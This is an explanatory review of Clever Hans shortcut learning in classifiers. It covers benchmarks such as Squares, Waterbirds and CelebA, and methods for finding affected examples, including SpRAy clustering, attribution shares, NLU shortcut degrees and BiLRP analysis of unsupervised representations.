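# Clever Hans shortcuts in training data: finding them with explanations and probes, and estimating how many examples in each group are affected

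## What a Clever Hans shortcut is and how it treats majority and minority groups

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes. It shows Clever Hans behaviour when it gets the answers right by using something that merely accompanies the right answer in those examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe several known cases: an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Such a model can score very well on new data from the same source as the training data and still fail badly on data from elsewhere. Anyone who wants to use the model has to find out whether it relies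 on a shortcut, and then estimate how many examples are affected, which can differ greatly between the large and small groups in a dataset.

The name comes from Hans, a horse who appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers with his hoof. His owner was Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. A commission found no trickery and left the matter to the psychologist Oskar Pfungst. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2013), his experiments mostly compared a condition "with knowledge", in which the questioner knew the answer, with one "without knowledge". In one experiment, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear and Hans had to add them, so that no human present knew the sum. Hans gave 3 correct answers in 31 tests, according to a passage from Pfungst's book *Clever Hans* reproduced in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020). He had been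 watching the questioner, whose posture and face changed slightly and involuntarily when the taps reached the right number.

Pfungst could expose this only with trials in which the cue no longer indicated the right answer. More of the usual demonstrations would not have helped, because the questioner knew the answer in those.

### Cues, shortcuts and groups

A cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Papers also call it a confounder, an artifact or a spurious feature. The core feature is what the task is about, and it keeps predicting the label when the data change. A shortcut is a decision rule that a trained model has learned from a cue. A dataset can contain a cue that a particular model ignores.

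*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Under this definition, no statistic can identify a cue, because whether a feature is a cue depends on the intended task, even if the feature accompanies the label in every example. In the real world, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. The background is a cue when the task is to classify the bird, but it would be the core feature if the task were to classify habitats. The survey calls correlations of this kind world-induced. It calls others sampling-induced because they arise in the collection of the data, as when a photographer's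 signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

A group consists of all examples with the same label and the same cue value, written as the pair (label, cue value). Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use this notation for Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird pictures with land or water behind the bird. Most of the pictures belong to the majority groups, (waterbird, water) and (landbird, land). A rule that uses only the background would label these correctly but mislabel the minority groups, (waterbird, land) and (landbird, water).

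A "minority" group here is one with relatively few examples, and it may or may not be a group of people. In Sagawa and colleagues' other dataset, the CelebA celebrity portraits, the label is hair colour, the cue is gender, and the smallest group is blond men. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists gender and race among the cues that models pick up, alongside image textures, backgrounds, infrequent words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data.

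Ordinary training does not steer a model away from the cue. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its average error on the training examples. Minority examples have little effect on that average, so a low average can mask poor performance on them, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. To compute it, they need to know which group each example belongs to, and most real datasets lack these group labels.

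### A worked case: the Squares dataset

Delzer and Bender built an artificial dataset, Squares, in which one can follow the whole process almost image by image. Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows a small red square at a random position on a plain background, with mild noise added. The label is the brightness of the square, dark or bright, and the cue is the brightness of the background. In the version discussed here, 98% of the dark squares sit on a bright background and 98% of the bright squares sit on a dark one. The dataset is also an easy case for detection, since a clustering method called SpRAy recovers its groups almost without error.

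| Group (label, cue value) | Size | All images | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark square, bright background | majority | 490 | 392 | 98 | 400 |
| dark square, dark background | minority | 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 |
| bright square, bright background | minority | 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 |
| bright square, dark background | majority | 490 | 392 | 98 | 400 |

The "all images" column counts the 1,000 images available for building the model. It excludes the 1,600 test images, which are divided equally among the four groups. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from random starting weights on the 800 training images. They kept the version of the model with the highest average accuracy on the validation images.

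That model classified every training image correctly in all four groups. It scored 97.5% on the validation images. On the balanced test set, it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% in its worst group, where it classified 7 of 400 images correctly.

A rule that looked only at the background would correctly classify 784 of the 800 training images (98%), 196 of the 200 validation images (98%), and half of the test images. The trained model's accuracy is within about a point of the rule's accuracy on the validation and test data. On the training set, the two differ only on the 16 minority images, all of which the model classifies correctly.

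The validation result looks reassuring only because it is an average. Delzer and Bender also report that the four group accuracies on the validation data have a mean of 49.7% and that the lowest is 0%. The groups contain 98, 2, 2 and 98 images, so the model must have misclassified all four minority images and one majority image. Someone without group labels would have seen only five errors in 200 images and had no reason to worry.

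Two numbers, the brightness of the square and of the background, describe nearly everything in a Squares image, so Delzer and Bender could also generate new images over a grid of these values and plot the model's output for each. The plot had the square's brightness on the horizontal axis and the background's on the vertical axis. A vertical line would separate a correct model's answers, but the line they found was nearly horizontal, which means the square's brightness had almost no influence on the answer.

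### How the model gets the minority right in training

The network can fit 784 training images using the background alone. The remaining error comes from 16 images that contradict the shortcut, and a network with far more adjustable parameters than training images can remove that error by bending its decision boundary around each of them. This is memorisation, which means the model classifies an unusual training example correctly but cannot do the same for new examples of that kind. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes it as fitting through configurations tailored to individual samples, and offers some indirect evidence. Its method applies one fixed perturbation to every training image and records whether the predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, this signal identifies minority images well enough that using it to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy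 from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that a model may follow the cue and memorise the exceptions, even when it could learn the core feature, because training favours solutions that memorise few examples. A large enough model can reach zero training error in many ways. If the majority groups are large and the cue is less noisy than the core feature, a model that follows the cue has to memorise only the minority examples, which are fewer than the noisy examples it would have to memorise if it followed the core feature. They tested this on 3,000 synthetic points, 90% of them in majority groups, with a core feature much noisier than the cue (a variance of 100 against 1). Large models reached zero training error but got about 55% of the worst group wrong on test data, while the best small model got 28.5% wrong. Increasing model size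 no longer raised the worst group's test error when they replaced the cue with noise or made the groups equally large.

Two reservations apply. These experiments gave minority examples extra weight during training. On the real image datasets, when Sagawa and colleagues left the weighting out, small models did badly on the minority as well, so size is only part of the story. And Squares does not quite fit the explanation. There the brightness of the square fixes the label, so a model that used it would have next to nothing to memorise, and economy alone ought to favour it. Delzer and Bender appeal instead to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer features that are easy to fit. A background that fills the picture is presumably easier than a small square that turns up in a different place each time. Their results elsewhere point the same way: on CelebA portraits with hair colour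 as the label and gender as the cue, which a network has to piece together from many details of the face, the worst group still reached 38.2%. (Hair colour may also be an easier core feature than the brightness of a small moving square, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for where a network stores memorised examples. A channel is a set of units in one layer that applies the same filter across the whole image; the paper calls channels neurons. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the researchers found the channels with the largest gradients for each group, meaning those where a small change would most affect the error on that group. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured accuracy on the training images again. Minority accuracy changed by up to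 11.96 percentage points and majority accuracy by at most 2.15. Choosing channels by the size of their weights produced a similar contrast.

Accuracy on new images mostly suffered less than training accuracy, which suggests that those channels did not hold general knowledge about birds. Zeroing the three channels with the largest weights changed training accuracy on waterbirds over land by 10.72 points and test accuracy by 0.31. For landbirds over water, however, the same operation changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy (2.17 points against 1.63). Earlier work had placed memorisation mainly in a network's last few layers, but when You and colleagues repeated the search within each layer separately, they also found sensitive channels across many early layers.

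The result is suggestive, but the model had memorised only part of its minority groups. In You et al.'s baseline, before any channels were altered, training accuracy was 47.8% for landbirds over water and 69.6% for waterbirds over land, compared with more than 97% in both majority groups. They also fine-tuned models to depend less on the sensitive channels, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.0% to 80.9%. That procedure also puts more emphasis on hard examples, so the gain cannot be attributed to reduced memorisation alone.

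High training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a shortcut. On Squares, even the training accuracy within each group doesn't help, because a model that had learned the brightness of the square would also score 100% in all four groups. Low training accuracy in a minority group would be a warning. When Delzer and Bender put a watermark of varying opacity on CelebA portraits and trained a model to detect smiles, the model failed to memorise the minority examples and got only 12.5% of its worst group right in training. But calculating that figure requires group labels, and anyone who has them already knows, or at least suspects, what the cue is.

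### Three meanings of "affected"

There are at least three ways to count how many of the 1,000 Squares images the shortcut affects. An image is cue-carrying if it contains the cue, cue-reliant if the model's prediction on it depends on the cue, and shortcut-conflicting if the shortcut gives the wrong label for it.

| Group | Images | Cue-carrying (dark background) | Cue-reliant (expected) | Shortcut-conflicting |
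|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark square, bright background (majority) | 490 | 0 | nearly all | 0 |
| dark square, dark background (minority) | 10 | 10 | about 2 | 10 |
| bright square, bright background (minority) | 10 | 0 | about 2 | 10 |
| bright square, dark background (majority) | 490 | 490 | nearly all | 0 |

The cue-carrying count is 500, but which images it includes depends on an arbitrary choice. Every image has a background, and Delzer and Bender gave dark backgrounds the cue value 1. Had they chosen bright ones, the zeros in that column would have become full counts and vice versa. Either way, the cue-carrying share is 50% in both the majority and minority groups, so it does not distinguish them. Counting cue-carrying images works better for a copyright tag, which a photograph either has or lacks. Even a watermark can be awkward to count, because in the smile experiment every portrait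 has one and an opacity of 0.5 separates the two cue values.

Whether a prediction relies on a cue depends on the model as well as the image. A natural test is to swap the background and see whether the prediction changes. Delzer and Bender did not test individual images this way, but their accuracies indicate what the result would be. The model nearly always misclassifies dark squares on dark backgrounds in the test set, so darkening the bright background of a correctly labeled dark square would almost always change the prediction. When it does, the model's correct prediction on the original image relied on the cue.

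The 16 memorised images should mostly keep their predicted labels when their backgrounds change. For example, the model labels a memorised dark square on a dark background as dark, contrary to the shortcut. If the background is brightened, the shortcut also predicts "dark", so the label probably stays the same and the image counts as unaffected. Only the four minority images in the validation set, which the model had not trained on and got wrong, should change their label. The "about 2" in each minority row is therefore inferred from the accuracies, and nobody has measured it. On the test set, where the model has memorised nothing, nearly all images in all four groups should count as cue-reliant. The cue-reliant share of the same minority group can thus be about 20% or nearly 100% for the same model, depending on whether one counts the images used to build it or new ones.

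Shortcut-conflicting images are the easiest to count once the groups are known. They make up 20 of the 1,000 images, all in the minority groups, and 800 of the 1,600 in the balanced test set. Most of the harm falls on these images, and methods that rebalance training try to find them. But their number is a poor measure of how widely a model uses its shortcut, because it leaves out the hundreds of majority images that the model classifies correctly by using the shortcut. An estimate of the share of affected examples therefore needs to specify which of these counts it uses, and on which images.

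Attempts to make such counts without group labels often use two kinds of tool. One is an attribution map, which scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, by how much it contributed to the model's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes such a map by passing the output score back through the network one layer at a time. High scores on a watermark or a background are evidence that the model's prediction for that one image relies on the cue.

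An inner-layer probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict whether the input contains the cue, using the activations of one hidden layer (the numbers that layer outputs). If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the cue, but the model's answer may not depend on it.

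## How well clustering recovers groups that are already known

SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) clusters the attribution maps of many images, so that images a model classifies for similar reasons end up together. An analyst who sees that the maps in one cluster all highlight a watermark can give every image in it the same cue value at once. These labels usually can't be checked, because people use SpRAy when they lack the true ones. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image datasets for which they knew the cue value of every image. They trained a ResNet-18 on each, labelled the images with SpRAy and compared the labels with the true values.

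| Dataset | Class A | Class B | Cue value 0 | Cue value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | dark square | bright square | bright background | dark background |
| CelebA Smiling | not smiling | smiling | faint watermark | opaque watermark |
| CelebA Blond | not blond | blond | woman | man |
| Camelyon17 | healthy tissue | cancerous tissue | hospital A | hospital B |
| Follicles | primordial | growing | small | large |

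The cue in Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images, is a colour cast that is pink in images from one hospital and more purple in those from the other. Follicles shows ovarian follicles at two stages of maturity. The valid criterion for telling the stages apart is the number of cell layers, but follicle size usually gives the same answer.

Every dataset except Follicles comes in two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, each class has 490 images with one cue value and 10 with the other. In the asymmetric version, class A is split evenly between the two cue values, and class B has a minority of 10. Each cell below gives a group's true size, its size according to SpRAy, and the label accuracy.

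| Dataset and version | Class A, cue 0 | Class A, cue 1 | Class B, cue 0 | Class B, cue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 490 → 490 (100%) | 10 → 10 (100%) | 10 → 11 (81.8%) | 490 → 489 (99.8%) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 250 → 248 (99.2%) | 250 → 252 (98.4%) | 490 → 491 (99.8%) | 10 → 9 (100%) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 490 → 470 (99.1%) | 10 → 30 (20.0%) | 10 → 12 (58.3%) | 490 → 488 (99.4%) |
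| Smiling, asymmetric | no usable labels | no usable labels | no usable labels | no usable labels |
| Blond, both versions | no usable labels | no usable labels | no usable labels | no usable labels |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | no usable labels | no usable labels | 10 → 11 (72.7%) | 490 → 489 (99.6%) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 250 → 195 (71.3%) | 250 → 299 (64.5%) | 490 → 489 (99.8%) | 10 → 11 (81.8%) |
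| Follicles | 401 → 434 (87.3%) | 125 → 92 (76.1%) | 114 → 145 (63.4%) | 660 → 629 (96.5%) |

Label accuracy here is the share of images in a found group whose true cue value is the one SpRAy assigned, so it is a precision. Finding how many images the clustering missed requires the group sizes.

In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, ten of the non-smiling portraits have an opaque watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 images to this group, but only 6 of them (20%) belong there. The other 24 have faint watermarks. SpRAy therefore found 6 of the 10 and overestimated the group's size by a factor of three. Its labels were still better than random selection, since 30 images drawn at random from this class would include fewer than one of the ten on average.

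Overall accuracy would have hidden this. Clustering gave 964 of the 1,000 images the right cue value, but giving every image the usual cue value for its class would have got 980 right without identifying any of the minority-group images.

On symmetric Squares, the labels recovered 19 of the 20 minority images and wrongly included 2 others. Clustering produced no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond or for the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling. Yet the model trained on asymmetric CelebA Smiling correctly classified only 1.0% of the test images in its worst group, so a lack of clear clusters does not show that a model has no shortcut.

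The Follicles row shows how a count can come out right by accident. The two minority groups, large primordial and small growing follicles, have 239 members in truth and 237 according to SpRAy. But 75 of those 237 do not belong, and the labels missed 77 that do. The two kinds of error happen to cancel in the total, though not within either group, so a count of labels needs correcting for both before it can serve as an estimate. (This row deserves some caution in any case. It lists 660 large growing follicles, while Delzer and Bender elsewhere give 459 for the entire dataset.)

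### Why the clusters missed the cue

Delzer and Bender attribute much of the failure to the cues. SpRAy did best with the simplest cue, background brightness, and failed entirely with the most complex one, gender. The poor result on CelebA Smiling surprised them, because a watermark is a simpler cue than gender and was also an example in the original demonstration of SpRAy. But their watermark varies in opacity instead of being present or absent, so there is no natural gap between the two cue values. Many follicles are also close to the border between small and large.

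They also blame the size of the minority groups, since ten portraits may differ so much from one another that their attribution maps share no pattern. Group size is a plausible cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the worst labels fall on healthy tissue, where both groups have 250 images. About 332 of the 494 labels given there are correct, and guessing would get about half right. Among the cancerous images, the same analysis found 9 of the 10 minority members. The colour cast, which is often faint, seems to have caused more of the errors here than a shortage of examples did.

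Clustering can also follow cues other than the one that defines the known groups. A few Camelyon17 images from hospital A have a black bar across part of them. In the symmetric version, most images from that hospital show healthy tissue, and the bars happened to occur only in healthy images. SpRAy grouped images by the bar, which prevented the analysts from finding the colour cast in the healthy class. On CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour correlated with hair colour in their small sample, but they could not test this because they had no true labels for background colour.

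Whether the Blond result is an error is debatable. SpRAy groups images by what influenced the model, but the test compares those groups only with the one cue the researchers had in mind. If the model did use background colour, the clusters revealed a real shortcut but failed the test because it wasn't the expected one. Gender was also a weaker shortcut than the cues in Squares and Smiling.

For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) guards against such coincidences. It tests whether each candidate cue is associated with a label in one part of the data, correcting for the number of tests, and keeps the cue only if the association is again significant and strong enough in held-out data. A similar check on Camelyon17 images outside the sample of 1,000 could have shown whether the black bar is associated with healthy tissue in general, but not whether the model uses the bar.

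### Choices left to the analyst

SpRAy turns each attribution map into a short list of coordinates, the spectral embedding, based on its similarity to the other maps. Dividing the maps into clusters is a separate step. Delzer and Bender tried four standard algorithms for this (k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN) and almost never got usable labels. Only DBSCAN occasionally did well. They suspect that the extreme differences in group size caused the failures. Plotting the embedding in two dimensions and circling the clusters by hand in the program ViRelAy worked far better. The labels in the table above come from this procedure.

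SpRAy has involved some human judgement from the start. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended SpRAy to larger datasets, calls the number of clusters a critical decision and notes that the method's inventors read the cluster structure by hand from the eigenvalues, which are numbers produced by the spectral step. The original SpRAy paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), used two-dimensional plots to help present the analysis to people. In the 2026 test, the labels themselves depended on how someone read such a plot.

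Delzer and Bender made their plots with t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that reduce a long list of coordinates to two while trying to keep similar items close together. When one separated the groups, the other usually did too. UMAP produced sharper gaps but tended to break the majority group into several pieces, which can mislead an analyst who does not know how many clusters to expect. t-SNE more often arranged the images in a smooth order from one cue value to the other, with no obvious place to divide them. Neither was consistently better, and Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several plots together.

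The results depended most on which layer's attribution scores were clustered, since scores can be computed for the units of any layer as well as for the input pixels. On symmetric Squares, scores from layer 6, in the middle of the network, formed two separate clusters for bright and dark backgrounds. Scores from layer 12, the penultimate layer, split the majority into fragments and followed the background less closely. For Follicles, symmetric Smiling and asymmetric Camelyon17, the best results usually came from the end of the network. This fits the common view that early layers respond to simple properties and later ones to complex concepts, but the researchers found the right layer by trial and error each time.

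Better-looking maps did not reliably produce better clusters either. On CelebA, maps that made sense to a human viewer often led to useless clusters, while rather poor-looking maps on Squares led to excellent ones. Delzer and Bender conclude that the maps need to be consistent within a group and different between groups, whether or not a person finds them easy to read.

The analysts knew the cue while they were searching, so they could recognise a good clustering. Delzer and Bender themselves doubt that someone who did not know the cue, or whether there was one, could reproduce the results. SpRAy would therefore probably do worse at discovering unknown cues than the table suggests.

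The test was harsh in other respects. Groups of 10 in 1,000 images are smaller than many users will face, and SpRAy might do better with hundreds of minority examples. The only evidence on that point is from Follicles, which has more than 100 examples in each minority group, and its minority precisions were middling, at 76.1% and 63.4%. The test also covers only one architecture, two-class image tasks and one designated cue at a time. Only one model was trained for each dataset version, so it is unknown how much label quality would vary between training runs.

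The label errors generally weakened later attempts to correct the model. RR-ClArC, a method that penalises sensitivity to the cue during further training, raised average accuracy over the four groups on symmetric Smiling from 51.3% to 68.7% with true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy labels. Delzer and Bender attribute the shortfall mainly to mislabelled minority images in the validation set, which led them to select a poor model when a much better one was among the candidates.

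### Other ways to find groups without labels

Delzer and Bender say they know of no broadly applicable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand. Several recent methods try to find the groups in other ways, though, mostly without attribution maps.

A model's mistakes are one simple signal of which group an example belongs to. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, train a classifier in rounds and send the examples it gets wrong to a separate "hard" branch. The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds over water in Waterbirds, 73% of the blond men in CelebA, and 47% of the benign skin lesions photographed without a patch. These figures are recalls, so they don't measure how many majority examples the same branches received.

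A theorem in the paper gives an idea of the answer. Suppose a share ρ of the examples belongs to the majority groups, and the model's prediction departs from the cue on a share ε of examples in every group. The model then misclassifies a share ε of the majority and 1 − ε of the minority, so the minority's share of all errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 95% and ε = 2%, the precision is about 72%. With ρ = 98%, as in the symmetric datasets above, the same ε gives 50%. The precision falls to one half when departures from the cue are as common as minority examples. The approach also needs a model that makes mistakes. The Squares model made none on its training images, so its errors could identify minority examples only among new images.

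The perturbation test in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* avoids that difficulty because it can flag training images that the model classifies correctly. On Waterbirds it flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 minority images, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. It flagged only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups, but those groups are so large that most flags were false. SpRAy's labels for symmetric Smiling had a similar recall (65%) and precision (31%) when both minority groups were combined, so most of its supposed minority examples also belonged to the majority. The data and models differ too much to rank the two methods.

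Other methods use features of the images. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) cluster the images of each class by features from a pretrained network. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters. This step doesn't use the classifier under study, so the clusters can show what the images contain but not what the classifier relies on. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as stand-ins for the true groups and warn that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting. They then generate extra images for the rare clusters and retrain the classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA. This suggests that the clusters were useful, although the gain also depends on the generated images and the retraining.

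*Let Samples Speak* uses an even simpler rule, which counts an image as a minority example if it lies closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of its own. The paper proves that this rule separates the groups if the cue is strong enough in the features. For example, a waterbird over land would then lie among the landbirds. The proof does not cover weak or complex cues, which are also the cues on which SpRAy did worst.

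## Measuring how far one prediction depends on the cue

Clustering puts each image in a group but doesn't measure how much the cue contributed to the model's prediction for that image. Two images of waterbirds over water can end up in the same cluster even though the model would recognise only one of the birds over land. Other measures score each example separately. Some divide the model's output among the parts of the input, and others change the input and measure how the output changes.

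### The share of attribution on the cue

If somebody has marked where the cue lies in an image, the simplest score is the fraction of the attribution map that falls inside the marked area:

attribution share = (sum of positive scores inside the marked area) / (sum of positive scores in the whole image)

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "horse", and the scores in its attribution map add up to 6 for the watermark, 3 for the horse, 1 for the sky and −2 for the grass. The negative score means the grass counted against "horse". The watermark's attribution share is 6/10 of the positive total, or 60%. Including the negative score in the total would give 6/8 (75%), and ignoring its sign would give 6/12 (50%), so two reported shares are comparable only if both treat negative scores the same way.

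The meaning of a cue's share of the attribution also depends on the cue's size. If a watermark covers 2% of the picture and gets 60% of the attribution, that is 30 times what an evenly spread map would give it. If a background covers 80% of the picture and gets 60% of the attribution, that is less than an evenly spread map would give it. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) allows for size by averaging the scores over the marked pixels.

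Even a large attribution share is not enough to tell whether an image is cue-reliant. Suppose that the scores add up to the model's output and that any output above zero means "horse". In the example, the output is 8, and removing the watermark's 6 points would leave 2, so the label would stay the same. If the grass had scored −5 instead of −2, the output would have been 5, and removing the watermark would have lowered it to −1 and changed the label. The attribution share is 60% in both cases. Real networks are also not simple sums, so removing the watermark may change the output by much more or less than 6.

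The measure also works only if the cue has a specific location in the input. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that attribution maps can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and cannot highlight something absent. On Follicles, for example, attribution could fall on the follicle whether the model used its size or its cell layers.

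### Checking maps against marked objects

More often nobody has marked the cue, but the dataset comes with outlines of the objects to recognise. A map that highlights something outside the outline is then a warning. Li and colleagues turn this into a rule for picking Clever Hans examples out of a large dataset:

Clever Hans examples = {f > θ₁} ∩ {localisation < θ₂} ∩ {faithfulness > θ₃}

Here f is the model's confidence in the class, and the three θs are cut-offs. An image qualifies if the model is confident, the map largely misses the object, and the map faithfully shows what the model used. Li and colleagues measure localisation by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object's bounding box. They measure faithfulness by starting from a blurred copy of the image, restoring the original pixels in order of their scores, and measuring how quickly the model's confidence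 rises.

Li and colleagues applied the rule to a ResNet-50 with maps from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. The images it picked out included correct "person" predictions where the map peaked on a horse or a motorbike, and "tennis racket" predictions where it peaked on the court. They also found, among the model's errors, pictures of a motorbike with no rider that the model had labelled "person". Those errors are stronger evidence than the maps because they show the shortcut giving a wrong answer.

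The rule produces candidates for inspection, but turning it into a count would be harder because Li and colleagues give no values for the cut-offs and the result would depend heavily on the explanation method. Averaged over two datasets and two networks, the highest-scoring pixel lay outside the object in about 25% of Grad-CAM maps, 46% of plain gradient maps and 49% of maps made by covering parts of the image. All three methods explained the same models, so these differences come from the maps, not from how much the models relied on context. The faithfulness condition should filter out bad maps, but it relies on half-restored images, which look like nothing in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, a few extra pixels raised the model's confidence from near zero to near one.

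Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compare maps with pixel annotations more finely. An anomaly detector learns from normal examples and gives unusual ones a high score. Their datasets mark which pixels are anomalous, such as the scratches on a product, so they could define

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the map and the annotation, which measures their overlap and here runs from 0 to 1. On photographs of toothbrushes, one neural network had a detection accuracy of 96.4% and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, which implies an explanation accuracy of only about 20%. A simpler detector reached a detection accuracy of 94.7% on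 pieces of wood, but its maps mostly highlighted the natural stripes rather than the small holes that were the defects.

This score can be high even for a model that relies only on the defect. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and the model correctly detects it from 25 of them, all with equal scores. The cosine similarity is 25/(√100 × √25) = 0.5, so a perfect detector would get a Clever Hans score of 50 even though all of its attribution lies on the defect. Detection accuracy is also measured over a set of images, which is why Kauffmann and colleagues report the score for each product type. For a single image, only the explanation part of the score can be computed.

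### Shortcut words in text

In text, an attribution method scores words instead of pixels. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, combine these scores with statistics of the training data to give each training example a "shortcut degree". They first rank words by local mutual information, which measures how strongly a word w goes with a label y:

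LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

The first factor raises the scores of common words. With three equally common labels, a word with p(w, y) = 0.01 that appears with one label 60% of the time scores about 0.006. A word a hundred times rarer that always appears with that label scores about 0.0002. The top of the ranking is therefore mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation. Du and colleagues treat the top 5% as likely shortcut words.

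An example gets one point if either of its two highest-scoring words belongs to this top 5%. It gets up to one more point if the model learned it early, because the researchers observed that models pick up shortcuts at the start of training. To measure this, they compare the example's attribution scores after the first pass through the training data with those from the finished model. The more similar the scores are, the more of this second point the example gets. It gets none if the two versions of the model predict different labels. The shortcut degree is the sum of both parts, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

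Du and colleagues tested a classifier built on the language model BERT. In the dataset MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For 51.3% of the MNLI examples, one of the two highest-scoring words was in the top 5%. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the figure was 26.9%. In one MNLI example, the first sentence is about raising national saving to 19, and the second is about national savings being 18 now. The right answer was "contradiction", but the model predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, apparently because of the number 18.

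The 51.3% figure is not the share of examples that rely on the cue. Function words make up a large part of any English sentence, so a word picked at random would often be in the top 5% too, and the figure should be compared with that baseline. A "not" can also be what makes two sentences contradict each other, so relying on it isn't always a shortcut. The attribution scores cover only the classifier on top of BERT, and by that stage each word's representation already contains information about the rest of the sentence. Du and colleagues use the shortcut degree to make a new model less confident on high-scoring training examples, which requires only a rough ranking.

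### Models trained without labels

Many image classifiers now have two parts. A large model, trained without class labels, turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation, and a small classifier learns to predict the label from those numbers. A cue that dominates the representation can affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar.

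The similarity of two images x and x′ is the sum, over all numbers k in the representation, of the products Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′). BiLRP makes an LRP map for each number in each image and multiplies the two maps:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every score in the first map by every score in the second. If a text label scores 3 for the seventh number in one image and 2 in the other, that pair of regions contributes 6 to the similarity. This gives each pair of regions a score, which is drawn as a line between the two images.

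For PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, these lines connected the written annotations on pairs of COVID-19 chest X-rays. The images were correctly matched, since both patients had the disease, but the similarity came from the annotations. Kauffmann and colleagues also trained a COVID-19 classifier on this representation. Its images came from an older US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital collection with no COVID-19 cases and a GitHub collection with both positive and negative cases.

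The classifier wrongly labelled 14% of the negative test images as positive. It made no such errors on the 45 NIH images but mislabelled 10 of the 25 GitHub images (40%). The 40% estimate is imprecise because the sample is small (95% confidence interval about 23% to 59%), but the contrast with the NIH images is clear. The source of the image cannot fully explain the errors, because a rule that called every GitHub image positive would have been wrong on all 25.

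The researchers then examined three general-purpose models. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give altered copies of the same image similar representations. For garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity scores depended partly on a text logo in the corner of the image, which the other two models did not use. For several kinds of fish, all three models responded more to the people holding the fish than to the fish. The table gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers built on each model's representations, with an ordinary supervised model for comparison.

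| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, person in picture | Fish, no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck results fit the maps well. Only CLIP lost more than a point when the researchers added a logo to every picture. The fish results are less clear. SimCLR did equally badly with and without a person, and the supervised model also lost accuracy in both subsets. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers reweighted the classes in the pictures with people. The models' wrong answers are more informative. On the pictures with people, over 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins's mistakes were predictions of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people,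 compared with 55.4% of the supervised model's.

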